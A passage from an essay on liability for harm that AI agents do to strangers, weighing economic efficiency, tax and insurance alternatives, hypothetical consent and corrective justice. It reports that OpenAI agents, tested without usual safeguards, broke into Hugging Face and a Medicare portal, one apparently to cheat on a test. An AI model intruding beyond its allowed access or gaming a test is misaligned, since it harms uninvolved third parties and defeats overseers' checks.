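|---|---|---|
| Rule favouring the poor: tax | receives $2,000 | pays $18,000 |
| Rule favouring the poor: accident costs | $500 | $2,000 |
| Overall position | $1,500 ahead | $20,000 behind |
| Efficient rule: adjusted tax | receives $2,500 | pays $19,000 |
| Efficient rule: accident costs | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Overall position | $1,500 ahead | $20,000 behind |

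Each person ends up in the same position under both arrangements and has the same reason to work. But if incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the first rule wastes an average of $250 per person on the wrong level of care. Under the second arrangement, the government collects that $250 and can share it out, so everyone gains.

This is a stronger claim than the Kaldor-Hicks test needs. The efficient rule and the adjusted tax together make a Pareto improvement, because the poor actually receive the extra $500. If a legislature adopts the efficient rule and leaves the tax alone, the poor lose $500 each and their compensation is only hypothetical.

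Kaplow and Shavell add practical reasons to prefer taxes. An income tax covers everyone, whereas a legal rule moves money only between the few people who have disputes. Some plaintiffs are richer than the defendants they sue, so a rule that favours plaintiffs will sometimes move money from poorer people to richer ones. And when a company pays more to people outside it, its customers and workers bear some of the cost, as users bear all of it in the errand example.

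This position can still hold developers liable. The efficient rule in Kaplow and Shavell's example is strict liability with damages equal to the harm, so the fishermen recover their full loss and miss out only on damages beyond it. Applied to AI, the argument supports paying strangers in full whenever that is the most efficient way to make developers careful and limit the number of errands. Strangers go unpaid only when other considerations, such as legal costs or benefits to the wider public, outweigh those gains.

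In those cases, people who hold this view see no remaining reason to insist that the developer pay. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, argue that a legal policy should be judged only by its effects on people's welfare. They give no independent weight to corrective justice, the idea that whoever wrongs another person must repair the loss. They do care about the distribution of income, but they leave it to the tax system.

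### Insurance in place of damages

Taxes can narrow the gap between rich and poor, but they don't repay a person who has just lost $6,000, so the usual proposal is to add insurance. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, point out that many accident victims are already covered by private policies or public programmes, so lawsuits add less compensation than people suppose. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, and an insurer can often pay without deciding who was at fault.

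Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for holding manufacturers liable to their customers is weak for many widely sold products, because regulators watch these products and buyers avoid those with a bad safety record. Studies of several such products found that liability produced no measurable improvement in safety. Polinsky and Shavell also object to damages for pain and suffering, because customers pay for them through the price and would not ordinarily buy insurance against pain and suffering.

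These arguments are considerably weaker when the victim is a stranger, because the firm can't lose a stranger's business. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this, giving the examples of fishermen whose waters are polluted by an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. The objection to damages for pain and suffering doesn't carry over directly either, since strangers don't pay the product's price and aren't forced to buy anything.

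Insurance also doesn't shift any of the loss to the users who gain from the cheap errands. Under negligence, the errands cause $3 million of harm to strangers. If 3 million people are at risk and all of them insure at a fair price, each pays $1 and nobody suffers a large loss. This is a real improvement for the few who are harmed, but strangers as a group are still $3 million worse off.

### The case for protecting AI developers

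Dean Ball, a policy researcher, takes a similar approach to AI in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball notes that American law limits liability for Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media, and that software developers have mostly escaped it through the terms their customers accept. Ball thinks software has driven most of the country's recent innovation and growth, and fears that tort liability, the ordinary civil liability for harm, could end this.

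The examples show that industries can thrive with a liability shield, but not how the same industries would have done without one. Cars and drugs, the products for which Polinsky and Shavell found product liability most prominent, are also widely sold.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a legal system that is harder on new risks will discourage products that create a new kind of risk, even if they are safer overall. Suppose a careful human assistant charges $14 for an errand and causes strangers $5 of expected harm, for which negligence requires no payment. An AI agent costs $12 and causes $3 of expected harm, but the law holds its developer strictly liable, so the price is $15. Users choose the human, although the errand then costs society $19 instead of $15. This is a good argument against applying strict liability to AI alone, but it does not settle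 whether to relax the rule for AI or tighten the rule for people, since either change would make the AI the cheaper choice.

Benefits that spread widely are harder to handle because prices don't reflect them. But Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning about taxes seems to apply here too. A weak liability rule encourages carelessness as well as innovation, while a subsidy encourages only innovation. With the $3 public benefit per errand, strict liability with a subsidy gives a net gain of $5.2 million. No liability gives $4.2 million, because developers skip the $2 check. Strict liability with a subsidy is therefore better unless raising the money does more than $1 million of damage to the economy.

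Ball offers two ways to limit liability without simply abolishing it. In the first, AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer would negotiate a contract for each use. Teams of AI actuaries would estimate the risks, and a florist would get easier terms than a hospital. The contract could include payments to third parties, and in return the developer would get protection from tort claims. Ball expects this to pay victims more predictably than lawsuits, which he compares to a casino. He does not think it would suit a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic, and he mentions collective insurance or technical standards for such cases.

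In the second proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government authorises several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Joining is voluntary, and certified developers are protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. (A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, proposes a different liability shield.) Ball thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a single regulator. An efficient version would require the same care a good court would and avoid the cost of litigating the standard afterwards.

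In the same paper, Ball accepts that developers must bear at least some of the costs their systems impose on others, and gives them a lasting role in preventing major harm to people who are neither users nor developers. The certificate is meant to ensure that developers take precautions against such harm. A stranger harmed by a customer's misuse would still have a claim against the customer, who may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay.

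### A stranger has no contract

A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional objected that contracts miss the central problem, in which a careless developer injures someone it never dealt with. One of them has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is as much a policy choice as moving it to the developer. The reader thought it more efficient for the developer to bear it, since the developer could have made the system safer far more easily than the victim could have avoided the harm. A hypothetical bargain cannot settle the matter either, because the terms a stranger would accept depend on what the law would give them without a bargain.

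Ball replied that contracts can help with some harms to third parties, and contract and tort can work side by side. He suspected the cases they miss were "relatively rare", apart from catastrophes, and thought people worried about AI safety paid them too much attention. He also doubted that liability does much to make companies prevent extreme risks.

The later breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal make harm to strangers harder to dismiss, though two incidents are little evidence of how common it is. The contract proposal fits the July breach especially poorly because OpenAI was testing its own agents, so there was no customer and no contract in which to write a payment to Hugging Face. Without a customer, protection against claims over customer misuse would not have covered the test either.

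When a contract does exist, both parties save money by promising little to strangers. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every contract to provide full compensation for third-party harm. Strangers would then do about as well as under strict liability, possibly with fewer lawsuits, and this may be the most attractive form of Ball's idea. But their protection would come from the legislature's requirement, which would effectively be a liability rule.

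### Two replies from inside economics

Chris Sanchirico tested Kaplow and Shavell's argument by dropping their assumption that everyone is equally good at avoiding accidents. He did this in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* (1997), a working paper that led to an article in 2000. In his model, if badly-off people tend to cause more accidents, setting damages slightly below the harm will help them, and if well-off people cause more, damages should be slightly above the harm.

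The adjustment is worthwhile because small departures from the efficient rule waste almost no money. If a court raises damages from $10,000 to $10,100, each collision transfers an extra $100 to the victim. The yacht owner who would pay up to $100 for the radar will now pay up to $101, so the waste is at most $1. Sanchirico concluded that some departure is nearly always worthwhile, and that its size is an empirical question.

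Kaplow and Shavell accepted Sanchirico's logic in 2000 but doubted that it had much practical use. In their counterexample, some rich yacht owners are clumsy, and they are worse off than their friends because they also stain their rugs and dent their cars. Under Sanchirico's reasoning, damages might then need to be lower, which would favor rich defendants over poor fishermen. Nobody knows which way to adjust damages in a real case, and the abilities that matter are hard to observe.

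This exchange does less for third parties than it first appears. Sanchirico kept the assumption that everybody bears the same harm. His adjustment benefits people who find it difficult to be careful, and he is unlikely to have had AI developers in mind.

In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, accepts, for the sake of argument, Kaplow and Shavell's economic case that taxes are the better tool, but asks what happens if legislators don't use them. New laws have to survive many possible vetoes, voters may not notice who lost, and small groups of winners are often better organised than large groups of losers. Delay also reduces the value of compensation. At an 8 per cent discount rate, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

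Liscow found only thin and mixed evidence. When state courts ordered more school spending, mostly to the benefit of the poor, taxes and other spending did not offset the gain even decades later. When courts ordered more spending on prisons, states appear to have paid for it by cutting programmes for people with low incomes. Liscow takes no position on which pattern is typical, but he thinks legislatures are better placed than courts to correct a rule's side effects. This suggests that a legislature that shields AI developers from liability has less excuse for leaving injured strangers unpaid than a judge who applies the negligence rule, because the legislature can compensate them in the same law.

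Liscow also argues that losers will not always be a random mixture of people. In one of his examples, a factory's pollution forces a laundromat to buy a $10,000 air purifier, and the factory could prevent this for $5,000. The Hand formula gives the same answer whether the laundromat's owner is rich or poor, because the loss is $10,000 either way. If the pollution damages homeowners' health instead, the rich will generally pay more to avoid it, so an efficient rule may protect rich neighbourhoods but not poor ones. Hugging Face's clean-up bill resembles the laundromat's, while the privacy of a patient's health records is closer to the homeowners' case.

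Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, argues that efficiency is not meaningfully biased. Even if that is right, an unbiased rule can leave a particular third party with a large loss that no tax change compensates.

### Income taxes cannot find the injured person

Two neighbours each earn $50,000, and an AI agent destroys $20,000 of one neighbour's property. If income tax depends only on earnings, their tax bills are equal before and after the loss. If the damage is to a business and cuts the owner's income by $20,000, a 20 per cent tax rate lowers the owner's tax bill by $4,000. Changing tax rates cannot return the other $16,000 without giving the same money to everyone else at that income.

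Kaplow and Shavell knowingly set this aside in 1994, saying that they were discussing the overall distribution of income and not what anyone deserves to receive. In their formal model, everybody bears the same harm, or at least the same chance of it, and nobody minds risk. A loss that falls on one person in a thousand is then no worse than the same total loss spread across all thousand. They also conceded that taxes would in practice leave a few people worse off, but saw no reason to expect legal rules to do better. That seems right for a rule that moves money from rich to poor, but it is much less convincing for damages, which go to the person who was hurt.

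Defenders can reply that the state should pay the victims directly. Kaplow and Shavell argue that when a government can identify disadvantaged people, as it can with blind people, it should help them directly instead of adjusting other rules. They also suggest that revenue from a tax on yachts could go to low-income people, "perhaps the victims of yachting accidents". A tax on AI services could likewise pay strangers whom agents harm. The state would have to find those people, confirm that an agent was responsible and measure each loss. Courts already do this under strict liability, so the tax scheme would save money only if it did the same work more cheaply.

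## Second position: people would accept the rule in advance because they gain over time

Some defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test argue that people who lose from one efficient rule do not need separate payments, because they gain from other efficient rules and would have accepted the whole set in advance. Even a stranger whom no tax or insurance scheme compensates has probably gained from some of the many other rules they live under.

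### How losses could even out

In 1939 Hicks urged economists to consider each reform together with compensation. Two years later, in *The Rehabilitation of Consumers' Surplus*, he gave a reason to worry less about compensation. He imagined a community that made every change that passed the test and no others. He thought that, given enough time, almost all its inhabitants would very probably end up better off than under some other policy, though he could not promise this for all of them.

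Polinsky (1972), in *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria*, considered many changes together instead of one at a time and proposed a "quasi-Paretian" standard, which requires only a high probability that each person gains.

How long this takes depends on the size of the gains and losses. Suppose each new rule brings a person an average gain of 1, with a standard deviation of 20, so a typical gain or loss is many times larger than the average. After one rule, the chance of being a net loser is 48 per cent. After n independent rules, the average total gain is n, but the standard deviation is 20 × √n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. After 400 rules, both are 400, so only the 16 per cent of people who are more than one standard deviation below average are net losers.

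Losses and gains cancel out only if the outcome under one rule is unrelated to the outcome under the next. If the outcomes of any two rules have a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the total becomes 20 × √(n × (1 + 0.01 × (n − 1))). For large n this is about 2n, and the average total gain of n is never more than half a standard deviation above zero.

| Number of rules | Net losers if outcomes are independent | Net losers if the correlation is 0.01 |
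|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 | 31% | 36% |
| 400 | 16% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 2% | 31% |

The last column never falls below about 31 per cent, however many rules the community adopts. A correlation this small can arise because some people are slightly worse placed than others under every rule. They may be poorer, live nearer to the hazards or own less of what the rules make valuable. In the example, 31 per cent of people lose from the average rule, and each further efficient rule can be expected to add to their losses.

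The way the test measures gains could make the same people lose repeatedly. In a draft critique, Lozada (2021) points out that the test would approve a theft, leaving aside its effects on incentives, if the thief could have paid the price the victim would have accepted and still gained. It would reject the same theft by somebody too poor to pay that price. People with little money are therefore more likely to be the ones who lose.

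If the average gain per rule were 5 instead of 1, with the same correlation, the share of net losers would eventually fall below 1 per cent. So Hicks's claim is plausible for a community in which efficient rules bring large gains and nobody consistently loses from them.

### Agreeing to the rule beforehand

Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, went further in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication* (1980) and argued that people in effect consent to efficient rules. He reasoned that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided nobody cheated, and so has no complaint about not being compensated. Posner thought that people similarly accept efficient accident rules, including ones that leave some victims without damages.

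His main example was the choice between negligence and strict liability for car accidents. In a hypothetical version, each driver under strict liability pays $500 a year for liability insurance, which covers everyone they injure. Under negligence, each driver pays $100 for liability insurance and $350 to insure themselves against accidents that are nobody's fault, saving $50 a year. Asked in advance, all of them would choose negligence, and anyone later hit by a careful driver would have no grounds to complain because they had already benefited from cheaper premiums.

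This argument is good, within limits. Every driver both creates and bears risk, they all know the price of both policies, and the insurance pays the victims. The people who give up the right to sue also get the $50 saving, so they are actually compensated, although before the accident. Posner acknowledged that nobody had signed an agreement, and compared inferring their consent to a judge filling a gap in a contract by asking what the parties would have agreed to.

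Leonard and Zeckhauser (1986), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Applied to Risks*, extended the reasoning to risks that governments and firms impose on people who cannot practically be asked. They imagined people choosing a method for making such decisions without knowing who they would be or what problems they would face. Leonard and Zeckhauser concluded that these people would choose cost-benefit analysis because it would give them the highest expected welfare.

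### Whether imagined consent is consent

Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, replied to Posner in the same issue of the Hofstra Law Review. He argued that a person who buys a lottery ticket consents to the risk of losing, which is different from consenting to the loss. He also distinguished consent from compensation. Cheaper premiums may compensate a driver in advance, but a person can be fully compensated for something they never agreed to, as when a government takes a house and pays its market price.

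The lottery player chose to buy a ticket, but nobody asked the drivers whether they accepted the rule. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already explained why that matters in *The Original Position* (1973). He was writing about John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly force a sale at $100 on Wednesday merely because the owner would have accepted that price on Monday.

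Dworkin allowed that imagined consent sometimes counts. A doctor who finds an unconscious, bleeding man may give him a transfusion because the man would want one if he were awake. The treatment fits the patient's wishes at that moment, so he loses nothing by not being asked. An OpenAI agent inside a Medicare portal is different because it was not there to help the patients, and there is no reason to think they would have let it in.

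Imagined agreement might still be shorthand for another argument. Suppose two poker players find a card missing in the middle of a hand, and one says the other would have agreed beforehand to throw the hand in. According to Dworkin, the real point is that throwing it in is fair, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. He pressed this kind of objection against Posner in *Why Efficiency?* (1980). Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000), however, defends using imagined agreement to justify principles. Even on that view, a defender of an unpaid loss has to show why the stranger would have agreed.

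The usual answer is that the rule was in the stranger's interest beforehand. Dworkin distinguished this antecedent interest from actual interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in a person's antecedent interest even if the horse loses. But antecedent interest depends on what the person knows at the time. A bet that is sensible before the race may be foolish at the same odds after the horse has stumbled. Anyone who argues from antecedent interest therefore has to choose when to assess it, and that choice can determine whether the rule was in the stranger's interest.

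### Users and non-users

In the errand example, the result depends heavily on the moment chosen. Negligence ranked above strict liability on the test because each errand includes a $3 public benefit. Suppose 3 million people are equally exposed to the agents' mistakes and share the public benefit equally, but only 1 million of them use the service. The table gives each person's expected yearly gain after subtracting uncompensated harm.

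| | Strict liability | Negligence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $3.60 | $5.20 | +$1.60 |
| Non-user | $0.60 | $0 | −$0.60 |
| Average person | $1.60 | $1.73 | +$0.13 |

Someone who does not know whether they will use the service expects to gain 13 cents from a negligence rule and would choose it, as Leonard and Zeckhauser predict. The same person would refuse the rule after learning that they will not use the service, because they would then expect to lose 60 cents.

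Repetition does not help non-users. Over fifty years of the same arrangement, a user can expect to gain $80 and a non-user to lose $30. Negligence passes the test when each errand brings the public more than $2, but non-users gain from it only when that benefit exceeds $7.50. Between those two figures, negligence can pass the test every year while the same 2 million people bear its cost.

Posner's drivers do not have this problem because each both imposes and bears the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made something like this reciprocity a condition for acceptable risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he started from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Taken strictly, that right would make ordinary life impossible, since nobody could drive through a town. Hansson therefore allowed an exception where the exposure is part of an equitable social system of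 risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

This condition is more demanding than Posner's argument, because an average gain is not enough, but more permissive than a right to refuse every risk. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from ambulances and deliveries, so road traffic might satisfy it. In the errand example, non-users under negligence receive $1 of public benefit and bear $1 of expected harm, so they gain nothing on balance. Under strict liability they are 60 cents ahead, which makes Hansson's condition much easier to meet.

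Other legal scholars hold related views about risks that people do not accept. Richard Wright argues in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that people generally think it unjust to create substantial risks for others merely for one's own benefit, even when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Mark Geistfeld argued in a 2001 *New York University Law Review* article that when people have not accepted a risk, their safety should weigh more than the injurer's ordinary economic interests. Both positions may permit a risk that also benefits the person exposed to it, so their application to AI depends largely on how widely its gains spread.

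### Who gains from AI

Many people do gain from AI. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. In 2025 they reported an average of $98 among users, or about $97 billion over 2024 for 82 million users. A person who values AI at more than $1,000 a year could bear a good deal of uncompensated expected harm and still prefer a world with AI.

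But people would have AI under either liability rule. In the errand example, users gain under both rules, and the legislature's choice changes their gain from the service by only $2.20. The $97 billion is therefore little help in judging whether users would accept a weaker rule in advance. To find that out, an economist would have to estimate how much prices would rise, or how many services would disappear, if developers had to pay for harm to strangers.

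Most of the world's people were not using generative AI in 2025, according to the latest estimates. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July of that year. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that roughly one person in six had used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025, including 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 14.1 per cent in the "Global South". Microsoft found that this gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year, although Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries.

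These figures are old for a technology growing this fast, and they miss indirect gains. A person who never opens a chatbot may get a better diagnosis or cheaper software because someone else used one. If adoption keeps rising, more strangers will also be users, and Hicks's argument will apply to more of them. Even so, people who use AI a little may share most of the risk but only a small part of the gain.

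Hugging Face fits the argument fairly well. It hosts AI models, so its business grows as developers release more of them, and it probably benefits from legal rules that let them experiment cheaply. It might well have accepted a lighter liability rule in advance if it expected to gain more than it lost. Delangue's later request for $100 million of computing power does not prove otherwise, since a company can regret the outcome of a rule it had good reason to accept. For an Australian patient who does not use AI, the argument would have to rest entirely on indirect gains.

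### Harms that arrive together

For gains and losses to even out over time, harms must also be roughly independent, but AI systems may fail in similar ways. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

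This result gives a reason to doubt that a person harmed by one system will be safe from the next, although it concerns wrong answers on a test and cannot tell us how correlated real losses are. A bank, a clinic and an employer may all rely on models with the same weakness, in which case one customer could lose three times from a single fault. In the earlier calculation, increasing the correlation from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the lowest possible share of net losers from 31 to 41 per cent.

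Correlated harms matter less when they are small and the gains are large. A user who gains $98 a month can absorb several bad errands in the same week. But no plausible run of later gains would make up for a loss that ruins somebody.

### Victims in other countries

Hicks made his claim about the inhabitants of one community, but an AI agent can harm people anywhere. The Medicare breach involved an American developer and Australian patients. Australians may gain from American AI, but they don't live under most American rules, so they cannot expect later efficient American statutes to make up for their losses under this one.

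The test does not specify whose losses to count, and that choice can change which rule ranks higher. In the original errand example, without the public benefit, strict liability ranked above negligence because it saved strangers $3 million and cost users $2.2 million. Suppose all the users live in one country and half of the harm falls abroad. If the legislature counts only its own residents, the saving shrinks to $1.5 million and negligence comes out ahead by $0.7 million. On that count, negligence ranks higher whenever more than about 27 per cent of the harm falls abroad.

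Suppose a second country has an identical service and its legislature reasons the same way. If both countries choose strict liability, each has a net gain of $3 million. If both choose negligence, each counts a gain of $3.7 million from its own service but suffers $1.5 million of harm from the other's, which leaves $2.2 million. Each legislature's change to negligence passes its own test, but both countries end up worse off than under strict liability.

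Bruce Chapman, a legal scholar, reached a similar conclusion about individuals in a draft of *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency*, where he argued that the systematic pursuit of wealth "can make us all worse off". Lozada describes a later version of the argument, in which three efficient contracts in a row leave everyone worse off than at the start, and identifies it as a form of the prisoner's dilemma. The two countries could escape their own dilemma by counting each other's victims, because the move to negligence would then fail the test in both. Each would gain $0.8 million, so both would have a reason to agree. A country whose people are exposed to foreign AI agents but which has no developers of its own has much less to offer in such a bargain.

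## Third position: whoever causes the harm must pay the person harmed

The first two positions allow a rule that leaves a harmed stranger unpaid if taxes, insurance or later gains make up for it. On the third position, the stranger has a claim against whoever caused the harm, and gains to other people do not cancel it. Courts enforced such claims long before economists began to study liability, sometimes against people who had taken every reasonable care.

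### A ship and a dock

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, and whenever a rope wore through they replaced it, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, and a jury put the damage to the dock at $500.

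In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good judgement and prudent seamanship, but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. The owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had snapped through nobody's fault and the ship had drifted into another dock, but the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it tied to the dock it was damaging. The judges compared the owner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. A dissenting judge argued that an owner whose crew takes due care is not at fault and that the damage was an inevitable accident.

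Keeping the ship at the dock passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if casting off would have exposed the shipowner to more than $500 of expected loss, which seems likely in such a storm. For the same reason, the crew was not negligent. The court accepted all this but still made the shipowner compensate the dock's owners. The dock's owners had dealings with the shipowner, whose ship had come to unload there, and could have allowed for storm damage in their fees, whereas a Medicare patient had no such opportunity.

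The case only partly fits the Hugging Face breach. Nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's database, so OpenAI looks more like the owner of a ship that broke loose. But OpenAI did choose to run the test without its usual safeguards, because it wanted the results.

### A debt between two people

Corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, is one explanation of why the shipowner should pay. On this view, a person who wrongfully harms another upsets a balance between them and must restore it. Modern defenders of the idea include Jules Coleman, who also criticised Posner's argument from consent, and the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib.

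Weinrib holds that a reason for liability must apply to both parties at once, as the one who did the harm and the one who suffered it. Deterrence is a reason to take money from a careless developer, but a fine would deter just as well without compensating the victim. The victim's need is a reason for compensation, but the state could provide it instead of the developer. For Weinrib, the only reason to make the developer pay the victim is that the developer wronged the victim.

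Weinrib's account gives a reason to reject decoupled liability, which tied with ordinary strict liability on the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the state kept the damages, it would be collecting a debt owed to the person harmed. A public fund that compensated the people harmed out of general taxes would be wrong for a different reason, because the developer would never have paid its debt.

Kaplow and Shavell object that we can conclude very little from corrective justice without a theory of which losses are wrongful, and that this theory then determines who owes what. The objection has force here because, if "wrongful" means careless, the principle goes no further than negligence, and careful developers owe nothing for residual harm. The crew of the *Reynolds* did nothing wrong in this sense either. Anyone who thinks that careful developers should pay strangers needs a further argument.

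### Risks that run one way

George Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that an injurer owes compensation for harm from a risk that is greater in degree and different in kind from any risk the victim imposed on the injurer. People on the ground do nothing to endanger aircraft, so the owner of a plane that crashes into a house should pay however careful the pilot was. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes anything for a collision unless somebody was careless. Fletcher derived this principle from a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

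He used the principle to explain *Rylands v. Fletcher* (the shared name is a coincidence), an English case of the 1860s in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the reservoir's owner pay, although he had not been careless himself (his contractors had). Fletcher thought the result depended on the setting. Miners had no reason to expect a reservoir next door and created no similar danger in return. He thought the case would have come out differently in textile country, which was full of mills and dams, because each owner would have exposed the others to much the same risk of flooding.

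Medicare patients pose no comparable risk to OpenAI, so on this principle OpenAI owes them compensation for any harm its agent causes, however valuable the agent's task was. But the principle does not entitle them to stop OpenAI from running agents. Fletcher accepted that society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and he saw payment as a substitute for the security they lose.

The principle may protect fewer people as AI spreads. If two businesses both run agents that occasionally wreck each other's bookings, the risk is mutual, and neither owes the other anything unless it was careless. Shavell's argument about activity levels supports the opposite conclusion, because the harm from excessive activity grows as an activity becomes common. Someone who runs no agents would still have a claim under either view.

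Fletcher also excused injurers who could not have known of the danger. A company blasting in Utah frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young, and the state's supreme court held that the company was not liable because nobody would have anticipated that reaction. An AI developer might similarly argue that nobody expected a model to break into another company to cheat on a test, though that argument has been less convincing since July 2026. Fletcher added that when an excuse leaves victims unpaid, they still have a right to compensation, which might give them priority in a public insurance scheme.

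Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's principle. He argues that two considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. For a Medicare patient, these probably give the same answer as Fletcher's principle, because the patient could do nothing about the portal and may gain little from the agents. Hugging Face's claim looks weaker on Slavny's approach, since the company controls its own defences and its business grows with AI.

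### Making the people who profit pay

The question of who benefits is central to enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the accidents characteristic of its activity even if it took care. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, defends this rule as fair, using a case from 1963. A drunken seaman named Lane returned late at night to a Coast Guard ship under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. On his way aboard, for no reason anyone could discover, he turned three large wheels about twenty times each. The wheels controlled the flooding of the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and both ship and dock partly sank.

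A lower court had made the government pay on grounds of efficiency. On appeal, Judge Henry Friendly thought those grounds were poor, because drydock owners can lock their valves more easily than the Coast Guard can screen its sailors. He still made the government pay, reasoning that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities, such as those caused by sailors returning drunk to their ship. If Lane, the sailor, had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would have owed nothing, because ordinary life in the community carries the same sort of risk.

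Friendly's distinction is fairly easy to apply to AI. When a developer tests how well its agents can break into computers, a break-in at another company is a characteristic accident of the testing, but a car crash on an employee's drive home is not.

Keating draws the line there because large losses disrupt people's lives in a way that small costs do not. If the $2 check in the errand example works by halving the number of accidents, one errand in two thousand does $6,000 of damage. Under negligence, a single stranger bears the $6,000. Under strict liability, the buyers of two thousand errands pay an extra $3 each. Shavell's model leaves out the benefit of spreading the loss, because everyone in it is indifferent to risk. Insurance would also spread the loss, but the strangers would have to pay for it.

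Fletcher and Weinrib objected that spreading losses has no place in a dispute between two parties, because it depends on who can best bear the loss and not on what anyone did. Keating replies that enterprise liability does rest on what the enterprise did, which was to impose a risk for its own benefit and then refuse to bear the resulting losses. On this account, the careful developer does nothing wrong by running the agent, but it does wrong if it fails to compensate the stranger the agent harms. That also seems to be the best reading of the *Reynolds* case.

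Judges seem to find reasoning from fairness natural. Keating cites James Henderson's study of product liability decisions in which courts openly discussed policy. Henderson found that courts decided cases on fairness more often than on efficiency, although the judges who relied on fairness had more trouble explaining their decisions.

### Paying to continue

A rule that developers must pay for the harm they cause leaves open whether payment permits them to continue causing it. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), the Court of Appeals of New York faced this question about a cement plant near Albany that covered its neighbours' land in dust. Its owners had invested more than $45 million in the plant, which employed over 300 people. The permanent damage to the seven landowners who sued came to $185,000. The plant already had the most modern dust controls available, so the dust was residual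 harm.

Under the existing New York rule, a court would order a polluter to stop if the damage was substantial, and $100 a year could be enough. The majority abandoned this rule and ordered the company to stop only until it paid the neighbours for their past and future losses. The old rule resembled a Pareto standard, because any seriously affected neighbour could veto the plant. The majority removed that veto but required compensation, whereas the Kaldor-Hicks test alone would have let the company carry on without paying.

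Judge Jasen, dissenting, called this "licensing a continuing wrong" and predicted that the company would lose its incentive to reduce the dust once it had paid. He was right about a single payment, which stays the same however much dust the plant emits afterwards. His objection does not apply to AI developers who pay for each accident, since they save money whenever they prevent one. The majority also compensated only the people who had sued. Jasen cited evidence that such dust harms public health, and anyone else whose health suffered would have had to bring another case.

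In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked why people should not be free to violate each other's rights whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that the violator would keep all the gains, because full compensation leaves the victim only as well off as before. It is much as if buyers could force sellers to accept the lowest price they would ever take. In Albany, neighbours with a veto could probably have held out for far more than $185,000. Another of his answers is that such a system would cause fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did, and nobody would pay you for the worry. Patients who know that an AI agent might enter their health records are in a similar position, and strict liability compensates only those whose records an agent actually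 enters.

Nozick nevertheless thought it would be too restrictive to ban every act that might violate somebody's rights. Where an act is risky enough to justify a ban, he held that the people the ban protects must sometimes compensate the people it restricts. For example, a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, but might never have caused an accident, should receive help with the cost of getting around. Nozick limited this compensation to bans on activities that most people engage in and that matter in their lives. A ban on some group of people using ordinary AI assistants might therefore require compensation, but a ban on testing hacking agents presumably would not. Keating notes that Nozick thought the fairest solution to airport noise was for those who benefit, ultimately the passengers, to bear the cost.

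### A practical test of the Kaldor-Hicks claim

Anyone who uses the Kaldor-Hicks test to defend an unpaid harm is claiming that the gainers could pay for it. Economists usually have to estimate whether this is true, relying partly on developers, who have an incentive to exaggerate the gains. Strict liability tests the claim in practice, because developers have to pay for the harm, and the service shrinks or stops if users will not buy it at a price that covers the damages. In the errand example, strict liability removed the 400,000 wasteful errands this way.

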